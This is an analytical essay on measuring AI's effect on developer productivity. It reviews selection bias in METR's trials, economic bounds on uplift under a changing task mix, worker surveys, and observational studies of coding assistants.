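The pay cut made it more expensive for developers to take part, and more so for some issues than for others. Suppose a developer is going to fix an issue anyway and would normally use AI. The issue takes $T$ hours by hand and, the developer believes, $rT$ hours with AI. Putting it on the list brings a 50% chance of having to do it by hand, so the expected cost is $T(1-r)/2$ extra hours. At an hourly rate of $w$, the expected pay is $wT(1+r)/2$. The pay per extra hour of work is therefore

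$$w\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

| Time AI is expected to save | Pay per extra hour at $50 | Pay per extra hour at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $950 | $2,850 |
| 50% | $150 | $450 |
| 90% | $61 | $183 |

Hourly pay makes it very attractive to list issues where AI barely helps, because the developer risks almost no avoidable manual work. A developer who wants at least $150 for each hour of avoidable manual work would hold back every issue on which AI would save more than half the time at METR's lower rate, but none at the higher rate. Real developers also care about tedium and about helping the research, but the calculation shows how a pay cut can remove only the issues that suit AI best.

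METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the increase in selection, and that lower pay probably contributed. METR can't separate the two effects, because the pay, the tools and most of the participants changed between the trials. It could have done so by offering a random half of the developers $150 an hour and the rest $50. If the better-paid half had then shown a larger benefit from AI, that would also have been fairly direct evidence that the other half were holding back AI-friendly issues.

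### Issues left off the list

When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One new participant said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

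Suppose a developer plans ten issues that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If the developer holds back those four, the study reports a time effect of -10%. Over all ten issues, AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 14, so the true effect is -30%. Randomizing more issues chosen the same way would only make the estimate of -10% more precise.

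METR argues that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. There is something to this, since AI can't save more than all of the time that a task takes. If withheld issues make up a share $s$ of the work and the time effect on submitted issues is $E_{\text{sub}}$, the effect on all of the work can't be lower than

$$(1-s)\,E_{\text{sub}} - s$$

Suppose half of the developers withhold a quarter of their work, so $s$ is 12.5%. If the measured effect is -6%, the true saving could be at most 18%, even if AI did all of the withheld work instantly.

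However, METR's survey reports the share of developers who withheld any issues, not how much work they withheld. The withheld share of work also has to be measured in hours without AI, because withheld issues can be very large, as they were for the developer who avoided 20-hour issues. Suppose a developer submits ten issues that would each take two hours without AI, and AI reduces the total time on them by 6%. The developer withholds one more issue, which AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. Only one issue in eleven is missing, but it accounts for half of the work, and including it changes the time reduction from 6% to 48%.

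### Issues that developers abandon

When a developer withholds an issue before it is randomly assigned, the trial still makes a fair comparison among the issues that remain. Abandoning issues after assignment can bias that comparison. Suppose AI has no effect, and each condition gets five easy issues that take one hour each and five hard ones that take five hours each. The average is three hours in both conditions. If developers abandon three of the hard issues when they can't use AI, the AI-disallowed average falls to about 2.1 hours, and AI appears to make issues take 40% longer.

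The forecasts in METR's regression would remove this bias if developers had foreseen which issues were hard. But the forecasts can't correct for issues that turned out harder than expected, which are the ones people tend to give up on.

In the early-2025 trial, developers promised to complete every issue once it was assigned, but most had other jobs and some ran out of time. Becker and colleagues report that three developers left seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished and four left six AI-allowed issues unfinished. Excluding all developers with unfinished issues gives a slowdown of 21%, close to the main estimate of 19%. Excluding only the three with unfinished AI-disallowed issues gives 42%. Becker and colleagues take these results as evidence that dropout isn't driving the slowdown. All the estimates do show a slowdown, but the trial was so small that excluding three people more than doubles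 the figure.

Developers dropped another 24 issues on purpose. Eleven turned out to be too hard, five no longer mattered, and someone else had already done three. The developers said they hadn't dropped any because of the AI rules, and METR's staff reviewed the issues and agreed.

Developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones, which leaves a little room to suspect that they dropped AI-disallowed issues more often. If all 24 dropped issues had been AI-disallowed, adding them and the 13 unfinished issues would bring the totals to 142 and 141, close to the even split expected from random assignment. The imbalance among completed issues may well be a coincidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

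Even if developers dropped issues selectively, that would probably not explain the slowdown. The main concern is the eleven issues dropped as too hard, because an issue can be too hard without AI but manageable with it. Even if all eleven were AI-disallowed, each would have had to take nearly seven times as long as finished AI-disallowed issues with similar forecasts to bring the slowdown to zero.

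The late-2025 trial had a clearer problem. METR reports that some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. That developer's times on AI-allowed tasks can only be compared with other people's work.

Researchers can recover some information about abandoned issues if developers log the hours they spend before giving up. An issue that someone abandons after six hours would have taken at least six hours, and statistical methods for incomplete durations can use that fact. These methods are of little use for an issue the developer never started.

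### Times that are hard to measure

In the early-2025 trial, the main gap in the timing data was the work developers do after a code review. For 27 issues that had not been reviewed by the end of the study, Becker and colleagues at METR filled in the average post-review time for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. They also tested an extreme case by assigning an hour to each unreviewed issue in one condition and no time to those in the other, then swapping the two. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

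Agents make it much harder to time tasks. Some developers in the late-2025 trial told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. For example, a developer might have two issues that would each take an hour by hand. They give one to an agent, work on the other with a second agent, switch between them, and finish both after 70 minutes. If they log the time from start to finish, each issue took 70 minutes, which is a 17% slowdown. If they divide the 70 minutes between the issues, each took 35 minutes, which is a 42% time saving.

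METR could ask developers to log only active minutes, as it did in early 2025, but people who switch tasks every few minutes will struggle to do this accurately. Timing a whole day's batch of issues would be easier, but every issue in the batch would then need to be in the same condition, which leaves far fewer units to randomize.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR says its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true benefit of AI for these developers, because some developers and tasks are missing from the study. For withheld issues, this requires that AI would have saved more time on them than on the issues developers submitted, so developers have to know roughly where AI helps most.

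The early-2025 developers badly misjudged AI's average effect, but they were better at ranking issues. AI didn't slow them down on the third where they expected the most help. If they had withheld that third, the trial would have found a larger slowdown. This supports METR's argument about the direction of the bias.

The early-2025 measurements give less support to the large savings that developers describe. On issues where developers had forecast savings of at least 33%, the measured saving was about zero. The developer who expected AI to cut an issue from 20 hours to 2 may have been right that it would help a great deal, but far off about the 2 hours. Agents had improved a lot by the time developers were holding issues back, so the forecasting errors of early 2025 may not carry over, but nobody has measured the time saved on the withheld issues.

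Developers may also withhold issues for reasons other than speed. After the early-2025 trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed most of them down. Some had said that working with AI took less effort. A developer might therefore withhold a dull issue to avoid doing it by hand, even if AI saves no time on it. In the example with ten issues, if AI had no effect on the time taken by the four withheld ones, the true effect would be -6%, and the study's -10% would overstate the benefit.

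The trial's other faults could bias its results in different directions. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The recorded times understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more with it, but overstate the benefit if they settled for worse code. Developers who abandon AI-disallowed issues probably make AI look less helpful than it is, as long as they abandon the slow ones. Errors in timing several agents at once could bias the estimate either way. Some developers also attempted different types of task once they had agents, so the time saved on the submitted tasks may not match the value they gained.

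METR is probably right that AI helped these developers more than the trial suggests, because the developers described withholding the issues on which they expected to save the most time, and their rankings were somewhat informative in the earlier trial. But the estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound, since even for the submitted issues the data are compatible with a 16% speedup or a slight slowdown. The trial also provides no evidence of how far the true benefit exceeds the estimate, and METR calls the central estimate a bad proxy for the real effect.

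### An outside reanalysis

METR published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), uses them to look for differences in AI's effect between tasks and between developers. If the effect hardly varied among the submitted tasks, it would be less plausible that it was very different for the tasks developers held back.

TFD estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This again suggests that developers have some idea where AI helps. The evidence is weak, since TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. Tasks above the cutoff are also bound to be longer, since AI can't save an hour on a 50-minute task, and the larger speedup might be due to their length.

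TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme results toward the average. The largest was a 25% speedup.

To gauge how much selection might matter, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. The two groups of tasks differ by 7 percentage points, so TFD gave the missing tasks a speedup 7 points higher than the observed ones. Averaging the observed and missing tasks gives a speedup of about 10% for the developers in the trial. For the missing developers, TFD started from the 25% speedup of the participant who sped up the most and made the same adjustment, which gives about 29%. The average across both groups of developers is a speedup of about 20%.

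TFD warns that this can't truly correct for selection, since there are no data on what is missing, and says the inputs deliberately lean toward large speedups. Some do. METR's "30% to 50%" refers to developers who withheld at least some tasks, so the share of all tasks that are missing could easily be far below half. Giving every absent developer the best result in the sample is also generous. But the assumption about the withheld tasks is cautious, because a 7-point advantage is far smaller than the one described by the developer with the 20-hour issues. If AI speeds up even a few such issues as much as developers believe, the true speedup could be well above 20%. Since modest assumptions can turn 6% into 20%, the 6% alone is weak evidence about these developers' work as a whole.

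### Getting the missing issues back

METR lists several ways to continue the research. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers follow the rules.

The pay formula suggests that higher pay could work even if AI keeps improving, because the pay per extra hour never falls below the hourly rate, however much time AI saves. A developer who would do manual work for $150 an hour has no financial reason to withhold anything from a trial that pays $150. But the heaviest users of AI probably want the most money to give it up. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports that many developers would rather have unlimited AI access than a 10% raise. Tripling someone's hourly pay for a few weeks is a much stronger incentive than a 10% raise, so the result doesn't rule out higher pay as a remedy,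 but it suggests that small increases won't be enough.

High pay can also lead people to work extra hours on top of their ordinary work, as it probably did in early 2025. Paying more only for AI-disallowed hours would cost less, but it would give developers a reason to work slowly during those hours.

Changing the odds of assignment might be a better way to save money. If METR allowed AI on 80% of issues instead of 50%, the developer who wants $150 per extra hour would, at $50 an hour, withhold only issues on which AI cuts the time needed by more than 71%. Matching the precision of 100 issues at even odds would take about 156 issues, but developers would have to do only 31 of them without AI, instead of 50.

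Many developers who won't give up agents for two months might do so for a two-day trial, and researchers who stay in touch with them throughout can make sure that they finish what they start. But a developer with a 20-hour issue can easily wait until such a short trial ends and then hand the issue to an agent. The trial would also have little room for large issues, on which agents may now save the most time.

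Researchers could limit how many issues developers hold back by drawing issues at random from a backlog that the developer wrote before hearing about the study. Developers could still refuse an issue, but they would have to record the refusal and forecast how long the issue would take with and without AI. METR could easily add such a record to any trial in which developers work on their own issues. The record would show how many hours of work are missing and whether developers expected AI to do unusually well on that work, though not how much time AI would actually save. At present, anyone who tries to adjust the late-2025 result has to guess both the missing hours and how well developers expected AI to do on the missing work.

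METR also considers randomizing by developer, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. If the assignment covers all of a developer's work on a project, they can no longer avoid it by leaving an issue off the list, though they can still postpone the issue. But developers who dislike losing AI on half of their issues will object more to losing it on all of them, and METR expects this design to make selection among developers worse. Developers assigned to work without AI may also quit, and if those who rely on AI most are the ones who quit, the two groups are no longer comparable.

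Randomizing by developer also reduces precision, because differences between people no longer cancel out. The late-2025 trial had about 14 issues per developer. If differences between developers accounted for 10% of the variation in completion times after adjusting for forecasts, the variance of the estimate would be about 2.3 times as large, and the interval around the combined estimate of -6% would run from about -21% to +11%. The loss could be smaller, since Becker and colleagues found in early 2025 that differences between developers explained very little of the variation after adjusting for forecasts.

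The remaining options avoid asking developers to give up AI on their own projects. METR's later fixed-task pilot did this by giving everyone one of two AI models. Questionnaires cost even less and can include people who refuse to join trials. In one that METR (2026) released in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The survey asked about value rather than speed, and its respondents weren't the developers from the trials, but March 2025 is also when METR was measuring a slowdown among people who believed AI was saving them time. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

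## Which tasks should count once AI changes what people work on?

To judge whether a trial's issues are typical, researchers compare them with the work developers would otherwise do. "Otherwise" can mean without the study or without AI. Suppose a developer who has used an agent for a year plans to build three dashboards next month that would each take four hours by hand. The developer would build all three without the study but none without AI, because they aren't worth twelve hours of work.

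The choice of which tasks to count probably didn't matter much in METR's early-2025 trial because, according to METR, participants didn't seem to change which tasks they did in response to having AI. Agents have since made some jobs so quick that people take on work they would once have skipped. Researchers have to decide whether to include that work in the average, and their choice can more than double the measured uplift.

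### A model of a working day

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe a person who divides a fixed number of hours among several kinds of task. A task of kind $j$ takes $t^0_j$ hours without AI and $t^1_j$ hours with it. The person chooses how many of each to do so as to maximize their total value $u$, which could be profit, papers published, or anything else they care about. Let $x^0$ be the old tasks, which the person chooses without AI, and $x^1$ the new tasks, which the same person chooses once AI is available. The model gives three measures of uplift:

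$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad U_{\text{value}} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)} \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, and uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value compares the value a person gets from a day with AI to the value they get from a day without it.

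Suppose someone spends six hours a day on core work and two on dashboards, both before and after AI arrives. Each unit of core work takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time to build a dashboard from four hours to half an hour. They used to finish half a dashboard a day, and now they finish four.

| Tasks | Core work | Dashboards | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
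| Old | 6 units | 0.5 | 8 | 6.25 | 1.28x |
| New | 6 units | 4 | 22 | 8 | 2.75x |

If the value of a day is core^0.75 × dashboards^0.25, the best split in both cases is six hours on core work and two on dashboards. The amount of core work stays the same and the number of dashboards rises eightfold, so the day's value rises by a factor of 8^0.25, or about 1.68.

These figures describe the same person using the same tool, and which one to use depends on the question. A maintainer who has to clear a fixed backlog can't substitute other tasks, so the time saved on that backlog is what matters. A company deciding what to pay for the tool should care about value. Uplift on new tasks is a stranger measure, because it depends on how long someone would have needed to do by hand tasks they would never have chosen to do that way.

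### Why value lies in between

The old and new tasks give a lower and an upper bound on the uplift in value:

$$U_{\text{old}} \le U_{\text{value}} \le U_{\text{new}}$$

The argument assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks available to them, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

The lower bound comes from assuming that the person gets AI but keeps the old mix of tasks. In the example, the old tasks now take 6.25 hours, so in eight hours the person can do 1.28 times as much of everything, or 7.68 units of core work and 0.64 dashboards. That day is worth 1.28 times the old one. The person will switch to a different mix only if it is worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 1.28x.

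The upper bound comes from the time the new mix would take without AI, which is 22 hours. In eight hours without AI, the person could do only 1/2.75 of the mix, or about 2.2 units of core work and 1.5 dashboards. That output would be worth 1/2.75 as much as the new day's. The person could have worked this way before AI but preferred the old tasks, so the old day must have been worth at least as much. The new day is therefore worth at most 2.75 times the old one.

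The more AI changes the relative time tasks take, the further apart the bounds are. In a companion post, METR gives the example of an engineer who splits the day equally between documents and pull requests, and whose output is worth the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from an hour to half an hour, the three measures are 1.33x, 1.41x and 1.5x. If it cuts the time from five hours to one, they are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x.

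Someone who sees only the hours and the tasks can't calculate the value in the middle. With a different formula for value, the person with the dashboards could have made the same choices and gained anything between 1.28x and 2.75x. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), an earlier draft, shows how much the gain in output depends on whether one kind of task can replace another. Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that used to take 10% of their time. If those tasks are useless without the rest of the job, output rises by 8.7%. If they can replace the rest of the job entirely, the person does nothing else, and output rises by 400%.

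### The parallel with prices

Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. Hours correspond to money, and the time a task takes corresponds to its price. When chicken becomes cheaper, a family buys more of it and less beef. A price index based on the family's old shopping basket understates the family's gain because it misses the benefit of switching. An index based on the new basket overstates the gain because the family would not have bought that much chicken at the old price.

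METR credits the inequality to the economist A. A. Konüs, who showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between these two indices under suitable assumptions. In the dashboard example, the old basket of tasks takes 22% fewer hours with AI, the new basket takes 64% fewer, and a day's work of a given value takes 41% fewer.

In an extreme example from Cunningham's draft, someone invents a way to turn lead into gold, and the price of gold falls by 99%. For a person who bought no gold before, the old basket of goods costs the same as it did. If that person now spends 1% of their income on things made of gold, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old prices. But they aren't twice as rich, because the gold mostly replaces steel and bronze that did the job nearly as well.

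### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks "Cadillac tasks" if people do them in large quantities only because AI has made them quick to do. Cunningham's draft compares this to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. Someone who would have bought the Toyota now gets a better car, but they value the improvement at less than the old difference in price, or they would already have bought the Cadillac.

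Whitfill gives the example of apps for personal use, which he began building once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother. An app that would once have taken him months now takes minutes. He built almost none before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him relative to the effort.

By the same reasoning, a person who won't build a dashboard when it takes four hours, but will when it takes half an hour, must think it is worth between half an hour and four hours of their other work. Uplift on new tasks is calculated as if the dashboard were worth the full four hours. If it is worth 45 minutes, the person gains 15 minutes, but the measured gain is three and a half hours.

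Kwa (2026), in a METR note on how productive Anthropic's researchers are, uses the lower end of this range. He says most of METR's staff get less than a 25x speedup on code they would never write by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. If they are choosing sensibly, code of this kind that would take an hour to write by hand must be at least 4% as valuable as an hour of the ordinary code they would write instead. This minimum is low enough that the code could still be nearly useless.

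Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say AI makes them 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests they may explain this gap better than measurement error or slow adoption. But the developers in METR's early-2025 trial greatly overestimated AI's benefit without noticeably changing their tasks, so misperception probably explains some of the gap.

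### Old categories can contain new tasks

Using the mix of tasks from before AI doesn't always solve this problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Anthropic's chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17% overall. Tamkin and McCrory took their categories of work from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and weighted them by how common they were before AI. But the time savings, about 80%, came from conversations that people had chosen to have with Claude. The estimate therefore may not measure uplift on old tasks, which would be a lower bound on value.

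Suppose an office worker spends an hour a day on memos before and after getting a chatbot. The old memos all required judgment, and AI doesn't help with them. Half of the hour now goes to routine summaries that nobody used to write, and AI lets the worker write these five times as fast. A researcher who applies the fivefold speedup to all memos will report a large gain on the old work when there was none. METR suspects that the 17% figure is an overestimate for this reason.

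Windfall Trust finds METR's examples, translating a paragraph and writing a memo, unconvincing because a chatbot can do both from start to finish and the database's categories are already narrow. That is a fair objection to the examples, but METR's argument still holds if people now ask for memos they wouldn't have written before. Chat logs alone can't show how often they do. The reweighting formula has the same weakness, because the shares $q_k$ can stay the same while the tasks within each kind change.

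### Where METR's trials fit

METR thinks the mix of tasks in both of its trials was plausibly between the old and new mixes. When developers listed their issues, they knew that each had about an even chance of allowing AI, so they had reason to list more AI-friendly work than they would without AI, but less than they would if they could always use it.

In the dashboard example, each dashboard on such a list would take an average of 2.25 hours, halfway between four hours and half an hour. If the person plans to spend six hours on core work and two on dashboards, the list has six units of core work and about 0.9 dashboards. The uplift on that list is 1.48x, below the 1.68x uplift in value. But someone used to AI might list two dashboards, which would raise the uplift to 2x, above the uplift in value. Even a perfectly run trial with an in-between mix therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper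 bound on value. Developers who withheld AI-friendly issues from the late-2025 trial moved its mix back toward the old one, but nobody knows how far.

METR's regression gives every issue equal weight, whereas the inequality compares total hours. For the new tasks in the table, which are six one-hour units and four dashboards, an equally weighted average would give 2.3x instead of the 2.75x given by total hours. For other mixes of tasks, the average could just as well exceed the ratio of total hours.

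The changing task mix also makes it harder to compare the two trials. Cunningham points out in a draft that participants in follow-up studies already use AI, so the tools may have changed the kinds of task they bring. Better tools could explain why the slowdown disappeared, but so could a shift toward issues that suit AI. Such a shift would have made the later result look better even if AI's effect on each kind of issue had stayed the same.

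A trial could measure both ends of the range by having each developer list the work they would do if they had no AI and, separately, the work they would do if they always had it. Researchers would then randomize AI within each list. However, developers would have to do half of the second list without AI, including tasks that no reasonable person would do that way.

Cunningham suggests some easier tests. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or add a small delay to each task, such as a minute of CAPTCHAs, and see which tasks people drop. If a developer gives up on a dashboard because it would take ten minutes longer, it can't have been worth much more than the time it was already taking.

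### Asking workers about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked about value and speed separately. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. On the three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x. For one of these questions, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

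METR had predicted that respondents would report a larger gain in speed than in value, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so the speedup is 3.9x even if the website hardly matters. The gap may have been smaller than expected because respondents do less of this kind of work than METR thought. They may also have had speed in mind when they answered the questions about value.

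The sample is a weak basis for claims about technical workers in general. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants, at an average of $200 each. The answers are also doubtful. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

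So the survey is better evidence for which measure rose more than for how much either rose. An engineer who reports 3x for speed and 1.5x for value may be wrong about both numbers but right that much of the extra output wasn't very important.

### How much work is new?

In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Respondents used Claude in about 59% of their work, so this additional work made up roughly 16% of everything they did.

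The exact percentage is uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents what share of their current work with Claude nobody would otherwise have done, and offered five ranges of 20 percentage points each. The lowest was 0–20%, so nobody could answer zero. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The respondents were also rating their own employer's product, on a form that asked for their names.

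The measures can differ widely even when this new work takes only 16% of people's hours. Suppose AI speeds up nothing except this work, which would have taken ten times as long by hand. The uplift on new tasks is then 0.84 plus 1.6, or about 2.4x, while the uplift on old tasks is 1x. The uplift in value could be anywhere in between.

Work that wouldn't have been done without AI can still be valuable. An Anthropic engineer who normally worked on back-end code built a complex user interface and said he could not have done it himself, "definitely not on time". Uplift on new tasks isn't a useful measure here, because the time he would have needed without AI is enormous or undefined, but the interface may have been worth a lot. Some of the small fixes that staff used to put off, such as reorganizing bad code, should also save time later. The survey had no question about what people stopped doing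 to make room for the new work, so it can't show how much they gained overall.

A much larger Anthropic survey, of 81,000 Claude users, suggests that being able to do new things with AI is a common benefit. Among those who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48% cited a wider range of skills and 40% cited speed, according to The Decoder's *Claude survey*. The sample was far from representative, and people can use a new skill on valuable work or on Cadillac tasks.

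### When the inequality fails

Windfall Trust reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's economists for their assumptions about how people value their work. The economists acknowledged that the assumptions were simplifications, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

The uplift in value depends on how one measures value. The most questionable assumption is that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. A team that can use only so many features may get much less than double the benefit from twice the output. If the dashboard example's formula for value were replaced by its cube root, doubling all of the work would raise its value by only 26%. The person would still choose the same tasks, but the uplift in value would fall from 1.68x to 1.19x, which is below the uplift on old tasks.

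The inequality still holds in this case if value is measured in time. Without AI, the person would still need 1.68 times as many hours to match the new day's value. With more complicated preferences, this multiple can depend on whether the target is the old day's value or the new day's. Uplift on old tasks is still a lower bound on the first multiple, and uplift on new tasks is still an upper bound on the second, but they may no longer bound the same number. So the economists' reply is right about the time needed to match a given day's value, but not about every numerical measure of value.

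Mistaken or poorly motivated choices are a more serious problem, because both halves of the derivation rely on people picking the best mix. METR notes that people allocate time according to the uplift they perceive, which may differ from the real uplift. They may also use AI on a task where it is slow today because they expect the practice to help them later. Kwa adds that writing code with AI can be more fun than the alternatives, and that company policy may push people toward it.

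Suppose documents and pull requests each take an hour by hand, and AI slows only pull requests, to 1.2 hours each. An engineer used to do four of each, but she enjoys using AI and wrongly believes it helps, so she switches to two documents and five pull requests. The old tasks would take 8.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 0.91x. The new ones take 8 hours with AI and would take 7 without, an uplift of 0.88x. If value is again the square root of documents times pull requests, it falls to 0.79x its previous level, which is below both supposed bounds.

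Something like the first half of this story happened in METR's early-2025 trial. Developers often chose to use AI and believed it was saving them time, although it slowed them down.

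## Do studies of everyday work avoid these problems?

METR's trials had problems because developers had to list issues and then do half of them without AI. Researchers can avoid both requirements by leaving developers to their normal work and comparing people or companies with more and less access to AI. Developers then can't withhold issues from the study or split them to suit it, and the data can include reviewing and other work that an issue list leaves out. After its late-2025 trial, METR said it would turn next to observational data, among other things.

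The drawback of studying everyday work is that the tasks are not fixed in advance, unlike in an own-issue trial. People with AI do different things from people without it, so researchers have no common task to time. They count output instead, usually lines of code, commits or pull requests per week, and have to assume that each unit contains as much work as before. Unless they randomize access to AI, they also need a comparison group that does as well as the AI users would have done without it.

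### Randomizing access at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) solved the comparison problem with randomized trials from 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers, and Accenture to 61% of 320. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 participants but randomized the dates, so some teams got it six weeks before others. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot and later shared the data.

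Developers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26% more pull requests per week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The interval is wide for a study of almost 5,000 people, partly because many of those offered Copilot did not sign up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by April the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. In 2025, when AI tools were much stronger, METR also found developers reluctant to work without them.

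Comparing users with non-users would have undone the randomization, since keen developers may also be productive ones. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference:

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{increase in the share using Copilot}}$$

If an emailed offer of access raises average output by 4% and 40% of developers accept it, the effect on those who accept is 10%, assuming the offer doesn't affect those who ignore it. Dividing by the take-up rate also magnifies chance differences, so a trial with 40% take-up needs about six times as many developers as one with full take-up for the same precision. Before the control groups got access, the offer raised pull requests at Microsoft and Accenture by an estimated 4.7%, with an interval of roughly -2% to 12%.

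The estimates for users were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. An earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, gave -39% with a very large margin of error. Including it lowers the average to 21%.

These gains are much smaller than the 2.3x speedup that Peng and colleagues measured with the same tool on a toy web server. Copilot may be less suited to real tasks, or the gains may be smaller because developers spend only part of their time coding. If a developer spends a third of the week coding and Copilot makes all of that coding 2.3 times as fast, the developer gets only about 23% more done, assuming everything else takes as long as before. Cui and colleagues mention both explanations, but a count of pull requests can't distinguish between them.

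### Smaller pull requests and wordier code

Cui and colleagues treat the pull request as a unit of work. They argue that a company's norms and conventions keep its scope fairly stable. If $N$ is the number of pull requests, $W$ the total work done and $s$ the average work in each, then $N = W/s$, and AI changes the count by

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{W_1/W_0}{s_1/s_0}$$

where 1 means with AI and 0 means without. If pull requests became 10% smaller, a 26% rise in the count would be only a 13% rise in work. If they became 21% smaller, there would be no rise in work at all. Random assignment doesn't protect against this, because AI itself would be leading developers to split their work into smaller pull requests.

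At Microsoft, commits rose by 18% and pull requests by 27%, so each pull request contained about 7% fewer commits. Splitting work into smaller pull requests would produce this pattern, but both estimates are far too noisy to show that this happened. Splitting is also less likely with a tool that only suggested code as people typed than with an agent that opens pull requests itself. Agents could also bias the count in the other direction, by delivering in one pull request what a person would have spread over three.

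Counting lines of code avoids the splitting problem but counts wordier code as more output. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had finished issues in both conditions. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). The developers had defined their issues in advance, so much of the extra code may have added no functionality, although some developers let the scope of their issues grow.

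### Comparing departments and companies

Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, counted lines of code at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In September 2023, Ant gave its coding model CodeFuse to programmers in two departments and didn't tell those in other departments about it. The researchers compared 335 programmers who had the tool with 884 who didn't, after matching them on seniority, experience and previous output. They report a 55% increase in lines of code.

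Nobody randomized the departments, although the paper calls this a field experiment. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the control group's change from the treated group's. The average logarithm of lines written rose from 6.46 to 6.79 with CodeFuse and fell from 6.44 to 6.24 without it. (One sentence in the paper swaps the groups, but the reported gain only makes sense this way round.) The difference is 0.33 + 0.20 = 0.53, which the researchers read as 53%. A difference of 0.53 in logarithms is an increase of 70%, so their 55% may understate the rise in lines.

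The method assumes that without CodeFuse, output in both groups would have changed by the same proportion. China had a week-long public holiday during the trial, which the researchers give as the reason for the fall in output. If the two departments using CodeFuse had a deadline and worked through the holiday, they would have pulled ahead even without AI. Matching programmers on past output can't rule that out, and with only two such departments, one busy project could affect a large part of the sample. Code that came directly from CodeFuse accounts for only about a third of the increase. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time saved, but they didn't measure time, and a busy autumn could also explain it.

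One such event is less likely to drive the result in a larger sample of employers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records covered 718 companies and about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

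| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved issues and completed projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; at most +12% |

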